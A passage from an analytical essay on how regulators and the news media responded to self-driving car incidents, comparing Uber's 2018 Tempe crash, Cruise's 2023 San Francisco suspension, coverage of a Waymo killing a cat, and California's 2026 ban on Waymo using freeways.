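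Ducey had known about the death for a week, but the footage and the report about Uber's performance were new by March 26. Salience and the company's record therefore explain the timing better than Herzberg's identity does. His motive is uncertain, because he would have written the same letter whether he was as shaken as he said or expected voters to be. The suspension also disrupted little, because Uber had already parked its cars.

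The video that alarmed the governor also made the crash look harder for an attentive person to prevent than it was. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than the recording suggested. A county prosecutor, Polk (2019), also concluded that the video probably did not show the events accurately, and asked for an expert analysis. Marchant and Bazzi still wrote in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020) that a human driver would probably have failed to see Herzberg in time, which contradicts the police test and the NTSB's findings.

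### The operator and the company

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to neighboring Yavapai County. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no reasons in her letter. She sent the case back to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

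Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. At the hearing, her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car, while the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Uber had settled with Herzberg's relatives soon after the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

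This outcome resembles the results of the shared-control experiments, in which participants blamed the human more when both human and machine made mistakes. A simpler, legal explanation is that prosecutors had video of one person looking away from the road, while a case against Uber would have required them to prove that a series of management decisions amounted to a crime.

### The rules after Tempe

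Herzberg's death changed surprisingly few rules for automated vehicles.

- Arizona changed nothing about how companies could test. In November 2019 any other developer could still test there exactly as Uber had, without an application, as long as a person sat in the vehicle. Ducey had created a research institute in October 2018, which was to help develop policy recommendations. The NTSB criticized the state for its "inaction".
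- Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, and officials there told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. To test above 25 mph, a company needs a second operator or extra training for a single one. The permit is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and the state asked each of them for more information before approving it.
- California began allowing tests with nobody in the car in April 2018, the month after the crash. It had prepared those rules earlier and did not hold them back.
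- The NTSB asked the federal regulator, NHTSA, to make companies submit safety self-assessments and to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied that March, and the self-assessments are still voluntary.

The city of Tempe replaced a decorative brick path on the median with rocks and added signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The path had looked like a walkway leading to the place where Herzberg crossed.

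Uber tightened its own testing rules more than any government required. It returned to public roads in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away.

In 2016, according to Issues in Science and Technology, someone asked Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's chair, whether the first fatal crash of a self-driving car might "bring the whole enterprise down". Hart expected such a crash to get a lot of attention. The Tempe crash did, but before the end of 2018 Waymo had opened a commercial ride service in the same state, in a Phoenix suburb, with a human still behind the wheel of most of its cars.

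### What happened in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman near Fifth and Market streets and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The robotaxi braked hard, ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. According to the California DMV's suspension order, the car traveled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before it stopped again.

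Cruise met with the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The DMV said, as reported by SFBay, that officials saw footage ending with the first stop, learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and received the full video on October 13 after asking for it. A Cruise spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the complete video "multiple times" at the meeting, but the Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account.

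Both sides may have been partly right. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and in January 2024 the firm reported that Cruise had tried to play the full video to regulators but that a bad internet connection had probably kept them from seeing it clearly. Cruise's staff knew that the car had dragged the woman, but none of them said so to the regulators, relying on the video to show it.

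### The grounds for the suspension

The California DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits on October 24, effective immediately. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* lists the regulations it relied on, and the two suspension orders explain how it applied them.

| Ground in the regulations | Permit | What the DMV held against Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicles are not safe for the public's operation | Deployment | The car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath, which increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it |
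| The manufacturer misrepresented safety information | Deployment | Cruise did not disclose the second maneuver on October 3 |
| An act or omission makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public | Driverless testing | The omission kept the DMV from evaluating the cars' safety promptly |

The driving failure in the first row is narrow. The order criticizes only what the robotaxi did after its first stop, when a person who knew that someone was under the car would have kept it still. The California DMV took this as a sign that the robotaxis might not handle a collision with a pedestrian safely, a judgment that applies to every car running the same software. Cruise accepted that judgment in November, when it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision.

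The other two grounds concern what Cruise told the California DMV. In its order on driverless testing, the DMV treated the omission as a danger in itself, because an agency that doesn't know how a car behaved can't tell whether the car should be on the road.

The timing helps separate these grounds from the injury itself. The DMV knew by October 3 that a robotaxi had struck a woman, but it didn't suspend Cruise's permits until after it learned about the dragging. It learned about the dragging and Cruise's failure to disclose it at the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more. Legally, either might have been enough to suspend the deployment permit. We can only guess whether the DMV would have acted as quickly if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting.

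Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver ready to take over. It stopped driverless operations across the country within days.

### Penalties, closure and the driver who fled

Cruise agreed to two federal penalties in 2024, both for how it reported the crash rather than for hitting or dragging the pedestrian. Its first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in September it agreed to pay the agency a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution. Uber had paid no comparable federal penalty after Herzberg's death, but nobody had accused it of hiding how she died.

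In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It did not cite the crash, although losing a year of driverless operation had made the service a worse investment. The two federal penalties totaled $2 million, so losing permission to operate probably did Cruise far more damage than the fines.

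The human driver who hit the woman first had set off the sequence and then left. Cruise helped the police identify the vehicle, according to CBS News, but the police had announced no arrest by the time GM closed the service. The extreme contrast between a ruined company and an unpunished driver is weak evidence of blame asymmetry, because the police can't charge a driver they haven't found, and leaving the scene is a crime in California whoever does it. Cruise, by contrast, had a known address, a permit, and cameras that recorded its own car's mistake.

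### Victim, machine, coverage or conduct

The victim's prominence explains these two cases poorly, because California acted more severely than Arizona even though its victim was unnamed. This comparison tests only one part of the identifiable victim effect. Both women were determined victims, meaning specific people who had already been harmed, but the public knew far less about the woman in San Francisco than about Herzberg.

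Some of what the public learned about Herzberg reflected badly on her. She had been crossing illegally and had methamphetamine in her blood. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, discussed both facts in a statement attached to the accident report and acknowledged that some readers might call it victim-blaming. This is the risk Hart and colleagues described, that attention to one person can invite blame.

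The machine's role explains why these crashes drew a response from a governor and a state agency. Thousands of pedestrians die on American roads every year, and very few of those deaths prompt a governor to write to a company. But the machine's role doesn't explain why officials acted against only one company each time. Ducey suspended Uber and let its competitors continue. KQED reported that the California order applied only to Cruise, although Waymo was also running driverless cars in San Francisco. If officials had objected to machine drivers in general, either crash would have given them a good opportunity to restrict every company.

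Media coverage influenced regulators more in Tempe than in San Francisco. Ducey cited the video in his letter and acted within five days of its release. The California suspension also followed bad publicity, including what *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (Hull and Welch, 2023) described as a series of high-profile accidents. But public opposition had been growing for months. The city had asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which shares authority over robotaxis with the DMV, to impose safety requirements before allowing the services to expand (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The CPUC approved the expansion in August 2023 anyway. Public pressure may have made the October decision easier, but it had not stopped the CPUC in August, and Waymo kept its permits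 in October.

The company's conduct best explains the regulators' response in San Francisco. Two of the DMV's three grounds for suspension concern disclosure, as do both federal penalties, and the company that had not misled the DMV kept operating. In Tempe, Uber's conduct and the video both help explain the response. The governor's office cited Uber's testing program as well as the death, and the suspension covered only Uber. In both places, officials singled out the company with the worst record at the time. Their stated reasons could be cover for a reaction to public anger, but that would not explain their choice of company.

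State law accounts for much of the remaining difference. California had required permits since 2014, so the DMV had a permit to suspend and written grounds for suspending it, and could set conditions for reinstating it. Arizona had not asked Uber for an application, so Ducey had to tell his transportation department to stop a program it had never approved. California wrote its first testing rules more than three years before an automated test vehicle killed anyone, so neither Herzberg's death nor the San Francisco crash can explain why California was the stricter state.

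## News coverage of robotaxi crashes: a cat in San Francisco and a death in Dallas

Arizona's governor acted against Uber after watching a video, and most voters know about robotaxi crashes only from the news. Coverage could therefore influence regulation simply by changing how common or dangerous people think these crashes are, even if people neither blamed machines more nor cared more about identified victims.

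### How coverage could affect regulation

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with recorded lists of 39 names. Each list named 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants who compared the two groups, 80 thought the famous group was larger.

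The habit usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Suppose that in one year *A* people die in crashes with automated vehicles and *H* die in ordinary crashes, and that the news covers a share *a* of the first group and *h* of the second. Someone who judges only by remembered stories will estimate the ratio of automated-vehicle deaths to ordinary ones as (*a*/*h*) × (*A*/*H*) instead of *A*/*H*. If the news covered every robotaxi death but only one ordinary death in a thousand, robotaxi deaths would seem a thousand times more common, relative to ordinary ones, than they are.

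Those shares are invented, but real coverage can be just as uneven. In May 2016 a driver died in a Tesla with Autopilot on. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017) wrote in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* that every major news organization covered the death, and that none of the other 40,200 US road deaths that year got the same attention. They expected an even larger reaction the first time an automated vehicle killed a pedestrian or a child. Vivid reports would also increase fear through the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the strength of the emotion it arouses. They warned that this fear could put off customers, lead juries to overreact, and provoke politicians into "suffocating restrictions".

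Their article was a commentary and did not test any of this. Part of the forecast came true within a year, when Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe made news around the world. The suffocating restrictions they had forecast mostly did not follow. Arizona kept its rules, and California opened its roads to cars with nobody inside about two weeks after her death.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how a single event can grow into a political demand. Someone voices alarm about a risk, and people who know little about it take the alarm as evidence. They repeat it, and the next person takes the repetition as further evidence, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Other people have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Journalists report the growing concern, politicians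 respond to it, and journalists then report the response. Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists and officials who keep an event in the news to advance a cause. They thought such campaigns sometimes draw attention to a neglected danger but can also push regulators into spending heavily on small risks.

If a cascade is under way, we should see coverage growing without new evidence of danger, people with an existing cause encouraging the coverage, and few doubters.

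### KitKat

Late on October 27, 2025, a Waymo picked up passengers on 16th Street in San Francisco's Mission District and, as it pulled away, ran over a tabby cat named KitKat. He had lived for six years at Randa's Market, a corner store, and neighbors knew him as the "16th Street ambassador". Three days later, Waymo confirmed to Mission Local (2025) that its car had killed him. The company said he had "darted under" the vehicle, expressed sympathy, and promised a donation to an animal rights organization. Two witnesses disputed this, saying he had stood in front of the car for about seven seconds before moving underneath.

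When a Waymo killed KitKat, federal crash reports already listed 14 collisions between the company's cars and animals, at least five of them fatal. Unlike those animals, KitKat was known to a whole neighborhood. People built an altar outside the store, and Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025) described the death as an "unexpected flashpoint" in the debate over driverless cars. The *New York Times* ran a story in mid-November and published footage of the incident in December.

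The cat's death also has an entry, *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* (2025), in the OECD's online monitor of harm caused by AI, which policymakers can consult. The OECD compiles the monitor from news reports, so it will miss the deaths of less famous cats that no outlet covers. Any measure of risk based on the monitor will therefore partly reflect editors' decisions about what to report.

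On November 4, Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission on the city's Board of Supervisors, held a press conference outside the store. She announced a resolution urging California to let each county's voters decide whether robotaxis may operate there. Robotaxi companies need state permits but not city or county approval (KQED, 2025).

Some of this looks like a cascade. The day before, Fielder had said in a video that Waymo's publicists must be hoping the story would die, and "that's not happening". ABC7 News' *San Francisco supervisor calls for new robotaxi rules after neighborhood cat killed* reported the remark, so her promise to keep the story alive brought it more coverage. The article also reported that customers at the store supported her plan. Fielder had allies with older grievances too. An official of the Teamsters, a union whose members drive for a living, spoke at the press conference,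 as did the vice chair of a transit advisory council, who complained that Waymos delayed buses. Fielder told KQED that she hoped the resolution would draw attention to car dependency and the loss of public transit riders.

But the demand for local control predated the publicity. In February 2024, 20 months before KitKat died, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 for its *Resolution supporting California State Senate Bill No. 915* (2024). The bill, by state senator Dave Cortese, would have barred robotaxis from a city until its government passed an ordinance allowing them. Cortese withdrew it later that year after an Assembly committee tried to remove its main provisions. KitKat's death gave Fielder an occasion to revive the idea of local control.

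None of the automated vehicle experts Mission Local (2025) contacted for its report on the press conference supported county votes. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University who also advises California, called the idea a "bureaucratic nightmare", but she thought counties should be able to ask for exemptions, for example around large homeless encampments. The most popular reader comments under the article mostly criticized Fielder or blamed the cat's keepers for letting him out. One commenter asked whether the city would also get to vote on banning human drivers. These commenters were willing to seem callous about the cat, though people who comment on local news are not a fair sample of voters.

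That commenter was referring to the pedestrians killed in San Francisco that year, at least a dozen by early November. Mission Local added that human drivers probably hit more than a million animals a year on American roads. The contrast supports the step in the psychological explanation from a crash to a public reaction. A machine's killing of a well-known animal prompted a political campaign in a city where people were regularly killed by ordinary cars.

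### Whether any rule changed

Futurism's *Spitting Bars* suggested that the cat's death might slow Waymo where years of activism, lobbying and vandalism had failed. Eleven months later California passed a robotaxi law, but not the one Fielder had asked for.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Cortese's new bill, SB 1246, on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2028. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the law will:

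- require remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a license valid in California;
- require companies to send a local technician immediately after a crash, or when emergency services ask for one;
- require them to warn local authorities if a whole fleet fails and may block traffic;
- let city attorneys and county counsel sue companies that break these rules.

The digest mentions neither animals nor county votes. In *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a statement from the senator's office, Cortese justified the bill by the trouble that disabled or obstructing vehicles cause for police, firefighters and paramedics. He had been trying to regulate robotaxis before KitKat died. Publicity about the cat may have made legislators more willing to listen, but neither the law's content nor Cortese's argument for it suggests that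 it did.

San Francisco's influence is easier to see in the bill's details. In July 2026, SFCTA's *Resolution Adopting a Support and Seek Amendments Position* (2026) established the county transportation authority's support for the bill, with Fielder among the nine commissioners in favor. The bill then required companies to give state agencies data on emergencies and obstructions only when asked, and the authority wanted the data made public every quarter. The final law requires companies to send the data to the DMV quarterly and the DMV to publish summary statistics. This is closer to what the authority's staff recommended than to any demand from the crowd outside Randa's Market.

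KitKat's owner, Mike Zeidan, told KQED that he would vote for more sensors underneath the cars, because "that could have been a child".

A company can also make concessions that no rule requires. In spring 2026 a car run by the startup Avride, with a person in the driver's seat, killed a duck near a park lake in Austin, Texas. Avride temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake. The full headline of Landymore (2026), *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, accused the car of fleeing the scene. The article also mentioned KitKat, so at least one reporter still readily remembered a cat killed five months earlier and 1,500 miles away.

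### Dallas, Los Angeles and Denver

On the night of August 7, 2026, an SUV hit a man on Maple Avenue in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. He died. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) and *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) both gave the order of events correctly in their headlines. The CBS News story attributed the account to the police.

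The Waymo was more prominent in the parts of these pages that search engines and social media use. The web address of the CBS report begins with "waymo-involved-deadly-crash", and the address of the accompanying video describes the man as struck by a car *and* a driverless Waymo. That wording makes two vehicles responsible for what the police described as one vehicle's collision. Neither headline gave the make of the SUV or mentioned its driver. People may therefore find this death by searching for Waymo, but not by searching for a carmaker.

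Two weeks earlier in Los Angeles, according to Waymo, a car had hit a woman pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. The police were still investigating when ABC7 News' *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) appeared. The headline named only the Waymo, so someone who read no further could easily have concluded that the robotaxi had hit the woman. The story came from a Los Angeles station, but its sister station in San Francisco also published it, so news of a crash nearly 400 miles away reached people in the city with the most active debate about robotaxis.

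The Denver case comes from Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

| Report | Vehicles in the headline | Account of the crash | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, Ardary and CBS News | SUV or car first, then Waymo | A car hit the man and threw him into the Waymo | Police |
| Los Angeles, ABC7 News | Only Waymo, in a "2-car crash" | A car hit a pedestrian, then the Waymo | Waymo, with the police still investigating |
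| Denver, Metzger | Only Waymo, described as not at fault | A human driver hit the Waymo from behind as it yielded to a pedestrian | Waymo; the human driver received a citation for following too closely |

Headlines about two of the three crashes were worded in a way that kept blame off Waymo, and those about the third were ambiguous. The journalists did not invent a fault in the machine. Any distortion comes from the choice of what to report and which vehicle to name, since even an accurate headline adds another crash to the ones that people associate with Waymo. Official statistics have the same effect, because NHTSA's reporting order covers fatal crashes involving an active automated driving system regardless of who caused them.

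An average of about 107 people a day died on American roads in 2024. If no Waymo had been involved, a pedestrian's death at night in Dallas might still have made the local news, but a rear-end collision in Denver that led to a citation for following too closely probably would not have.

### Measuring coverage and its effects

These few headlines can't show how uneven the coverage is, because they all come from stories that mention Waymo. To measure it properly, researchers would start from police records and match crashes that involved automated vehicles to crashes that didn't, by city, severity and type of victim. They would then compare how many of each made the news, how long the stories were, and which party appeared in the headlines. This would give an estimate of *a*/*h*, the factor by which coverage exaggerates the relative frequency of robotaxi crashes.

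Research on ordinary crashes suggests that the wording of a news report can affect whom readers blame. In an experiment published in 2019, Tara Goddard and colleagues gave 999 people one of three versions of a report about a driver hitting a pedestrian. The facts of the crash were the same in each version, but people who read the one focused on the driver blamed the driver more and the pedestrian less than those who read the one focused on the pedestrian. A headline that names only Waymo could shift blame in a similar way, although the experiment did not include an automated vehicle.

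In late 2017, 63% of American drivers told the American Automobile Association that they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share was 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the widely reported Tempe crash and a fatal crash in California of a Tesla on Autopilot. It was still 71% the following January. Each survey covered about a thousand people.

With samples of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a rise of ten percentage points. But the surveys had no comparison group that missed the news, and they don't show how much each crash contributed. Fear had also been higher in early 2017, before anyone died in Tempe, at 78%, and it then fell by 15 points in less than a year. The publicity of March 2018 seems to have reversed only part of that decline, leaving fewer people afraid than 14 months earlier. Being afraid to ride is also closer to algorithm aversion than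 to wanting a regulator to act.

The surveys and the experiment measure only the opinions of ordinary people, so evidence that news coverage influences officials has to come from cases. In the KitKat case, the coverage led to a proposal but not to the rule the proposal called for.

### Novelty as a reason for coverage

Journalists can reply that heavier coverage of robotaxis is a sensible use of limited attention because the machines are new. An early failure may reveal a fault that nobody outside the company knew about, whereas the public learns almost nothing new about driving from the 40,000th road death of the year.

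KitKat's death fits this defense better than one might expect. Cummings told Mission Local that a person who saw a cat go under a car would understand that it was still there and check before driving off. The Waymo almost certainly detected KitKat while he was in front of it, but it could not detect him underneath, and its software did not account for his still being there. Scott Moura, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, connected this to the Cruise crash of 2023. Automated vehicles have no sensors underneath because dirt would soon cover them. Two years after a person was seriously injured under a Cruise robotaxi, Waymo's car still had a similar blind spot, and most people in San Francisco learned of it through KitKat's death.

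Coverage of this kind can inform people about a type of failure while misleading them about its frequency. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan thought companies should prepare the public for accidents and officials should explain the actual level of risk. If officials had to act, the researchers preferred "fear placebos", inexpensive and visible gestures that calm people without giving up the benefits of the technology. Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, tried something like preparing the public on the day KitKat was hit, when she told an audience that a robotaxi would inevitably kill someone and that society would accept it. Cummings called the speech "hubristic". Such preparation evidently works less well when the company declines to release video of its last accident, as Waymo did.

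Novelty is a weaker defense for covering the Denver collision, in which a human driver made a familiar mistake, and some near misses. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a father's account of a Waymo that stopped within 13 feet of his two-year-old daughter after she fell in a crosswalk. Waymo said the car would not have hit her. The distance alone can't establish whether this was a narrow escape or an example of the system working. By then, three years had passed since the state approved paid driverless service across San Francisco. If novelty were the main reason for the coverage, a car that stopped in time should have been becoming less newsworthy.

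## The 2026 freeway orders against Waymo: strict action without a victim

In 2023 California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a woman. In November 2026 the state barred Waymo from all its freeways after incidents that, according to Waymo, involved no collision and injured nobody. The same agency made both decisions, so the Waymo order is a good test of whether regulators need a victim before they act. Waymo had a long record of crashing less often than human drivers, so the order also shows how much weight a regulator gives to average risk.

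### From the first closures to the ban

Waymo began selling freeway rides in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. That month the company stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV later referred to "prior restrictions" as well as corrective actions after the May incidents.

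In June Waymo recalled its cars because, in several incidents, they had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Waymo reported more than a dozen such incursions to federal regulators, according to Potter. After updating its software, the company gradually returned to the freeways, starting in late July.

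On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back the vehicles behind them, a maneuver called a traffic break. A widely shared video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

The restrictions took effect on November 11, according to the DMV statement reported by MyNewsLA and Paoletto. Some reports date the ban to November 17, when the DMV announced it. The restrictions apply to Waymo's driverless testing permit as well as its deployment permit, so a Waymo with nobody at the wheel can't use a California freeway even without passengers. The company can still test on freeways with a specialist in the driver's seat.

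The order has no end date. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported that the DMV had lifted it.

Waymo went further than the order required by also pausing driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, to evaluate its performance. Waymo loses money by taking cars off freeways, so it probably thought the problem was real. But it may also have feared that a freeway death in Arizona would damage its reputation, so the pause doesn't prove that the danger was large.

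### What the law required the DMV to find

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a December 2025 draft of the rules the state adopted the following April, lets the DMV restrict a company's deployment permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard." Normally, the DMV has to give the company 30 days' written notice before suspending or revoking a permit. After an immediate restriction, the company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

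That procedure does not require an injury. The draft's reasons for demanding information from a company include delaying traffic, obstructing an emergency vehicle, and disobeying a first responder's directions, none of which requires a crash. Under the adopted rules, local officials can also declare a zone off limits to automated vehicles during an emergency, and a company whose cars enter it may face a restriction or suspension, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

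The April rules also gave the DMV explicit power to impose targeted restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather. This helps explain why the DMV only removed Waymo from freeways in 2026, after stopping all of Cruise's driverless operations in 2023. Waymo's cars kept providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets, mostly in the same cities. The DMV could have restricted Waymo much more if it had simply become hostile to machine drivers.

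Under the draft, the DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied from the company's data that the fault is gone. Such a restriction works as a demand for repair, and its length depends partly on how quickly the company can fix the software. A punishment for past conduct would more naturally be a fine or a fixed-term restriction.

These rules allowed the DMV to act without a victim, but they don't fully explain why it did, because officials still have to judge whether a hazard is imminent. Even the ordinary standard leaves them a lot of discretion. The law blog Inside Global Tech points out that the adopted rules let the DMV revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk" but don't define the term. An official who was unusually frightened of machines could use the same legal language as one who had weighed the risk calmly.

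### No victim, but a widely shared video

The order is strong evidence against the claim that regulators need an identified victim before they become strict. It protects statistical victims. The DMV's statement described them only as construction workers in the zones, and nobody could say which worker a Waymo might have hit.

The video can have been at most part of the DMV's reason, because the DMV based its finding on "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which are a different kind of incident. This weakens one possible defense of the claim, that the video showed a patrol officer in danger and people can sympathize with someone who was nearly hurt.

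Before the freeway ban, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school, and federal officials opened an investigation, according to a headline that accompanies ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). When the DMV imposed the ban, it cited incidents in which, by Waymo's account, the cars hit nobody, and it did not cite the collision with the child. If sympathy for victims determined how strictly regulators act, we would expect a harsher response to the child's injury than to cars driving into a closed lane.

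Salience is harder to rule out. The DMV acted five days after the incident on Interstate 280, and video of it spread widely before the public knew about the order. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson said the attempt to bypass the traffic break had contributed to the decision. The DMV might have acted more slowly or asked for another software update if nobody had filmed the incident.

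However, two facts limit how much the video can explain. The first restrictions and the recall came months before anyone recorded it, and the DMV did not announce its order until six days after imposing it. An agency that wanted to calm the public would have had reason to announce the order at once, while people were still sharing the video.

The failed repair better explains the timing. In May the DMV faced a new problem and a company that was working on it. By November Waymo had paused service, recalled its cars, updated the software and resumed service, and its cars were again entering construction zones. The second set of incidents showed that the fix was inadequate and gave the DMV a reason to doubt Waymo's judgment about when its cars were ready. As with Cruise, the DMV restricted only the company whose conduct it questioned.

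The DMV also faced pressure from the Teamsters (2026), who sued it in Alameda Superior Court over the rules that allowed tests of driverless heavy trucks on California's roads. In its August announcement, the union cited Waymo's robotaxis as evidence, arguing that their dangers would grow with trucks up to 16 times heavier moving at highway speeds. The DMV had just approved tests of such trucks, so it would have found it awkward to tolerate much smaller automated vehicles driving into freeway work zones. There is no evidence that the suit influenced the November order, but it shows that the agency could expect criticism for leniency from opponents who were able to sue and had a direct economic interest.

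Officials may also consider whom the public would blame. If a Waymo killed a construction worker after more than a dozen incursions, there would be an identified victim, and reporters would ask why the DMV had left the cars on the freeway. If the ban instead leads someone to take a human-driven taxi and die in a crash, that passenger will be a statistical victim, and nobody will connect the death to the DMV.

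This suggests a revised psychological explanation, in which officials act to avoid the reaction to a future victim. It fits the Waymo order much better than the original explanation, but it is much harder to test because it predicts strict action both before and after an injury. To distinguish it from ordinary prevention, researchers would need to check whether officials are slower to prevent deaths that would cause little outcry.

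### Waymo's record and the factor of 20

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers in similar conditions, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

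For bias to outweigh this record, the weight *w* from the Dutch experiment would have to be greater than the ratio of human drivers' serious crashes to Waymo's. Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes, or 5 for every 100 by human drivers, so a crash caused by a machine would have to count more than 100/5 = 20 times as much as one caused by a human driver.

| Type of crash | Reduction reported by Waymo | Crashes left for every 100 by human drivers | Weight *w* above which human drivers look better |
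|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 18 | 5.6 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 7 | 14.3 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 5 | 20 |

The two Dutch estimates for deaths from technical failure, about 1.5 and 4, are below every threshold in the table, so they would not justify removing Waymo's cars on the average record alone.

The factor of 20 is sensitive to small errors. If the true reduction in serious crashes were 90%, the threshold would be 10, and at 80% it would be 5. The comparison also depends on how closely the human drivers' routes and conditions match Waymo's, and an exact match is difficult to achieve.

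The record is much less informative about deaths. NHTSA estimated that American roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, 270 million miles of human driving would have led to roughly three deaths. That number is so small that one or two deaths could greatly change the comparison. It is also a rough guide, because city streets differ from the national mix of roads.

### Why an average may not settle a freeway defect

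The May and November incidents would not change any of Waymo's three percentages, because a car that enters a construction zone and hits nothing has not crashed. More incidents of the same kind would not change them either. The percentages measure past harm, while the DMV was trying to judge the chance of harm from a particular kind of mistake.

Waymo's figures also can't show whether the software update solved the problem with construction zones, because they end in June and the cars returned to the freeways with the update in late July. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make its whole record harder to interpret.

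Averages can also hide a weakness on one type of road. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of Waymo's miles were on freeways. If its cars had 97% fewer serious crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets but exactly as many on freeways, the combined rate would be

0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.049

of the human rate. The company could then accurately report 95% fewer serious crashes even though its cars were no safer than human drivers on freeways. Passengers could ride on California freeways for only about six months of the period covered, so the freeway share may have been small. That doesn't mean Waymo's freeway driving was actually this bad. It means the overall figure can't tell us.

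The absence of injuries is also weak evidence. If 15 cars had entered construction zones without hurting anyone, the chance of injury per entry could still be anywhere from almost zero to 18%. Even at 18%, 15 entries in a row would cause no injuries about 5% of the time. The three cars on Highway 101 add less evidence than three independent cases would, because they ran similar software and entered the same closure.

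None of this proves that the ban made people safer. Some passengers will take longer trips on surface streets, where there are more pedestrians and intersections. Others will use human-driven cars on the freeway. If Waymo's cars were otherwise much safer than human drivers on freeways, the extra crashes could outweigh the injuries the ban prevents in construction zones.

To settle the question, the DMV would need to know at least how often Waymo's cars crash on freeways, how often they enter closures, and how often human drivers do the same. The DMV's public statement includes no such comparison. California's new rules require companies to report the miles their automated vehicles travel, data that federal regulators do not collect. But under the December 2025 draft, companies report each vehicle's total miles without separating them by road type, so the DMV would have to ask for more data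 to calculate a freeway crash rate.

A simpler argument for the order needs none of these numbers. If a defect can be repaired, a product's being better than its rivals on average is no reason to leave the defect in place. This argument depends on how long the repair takes. A ban of a few weeks does little harm if the cars continue to run on other roads, but a ban of several years could do a lot, and the average record would then matter more.

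### How much safer the cars have to be

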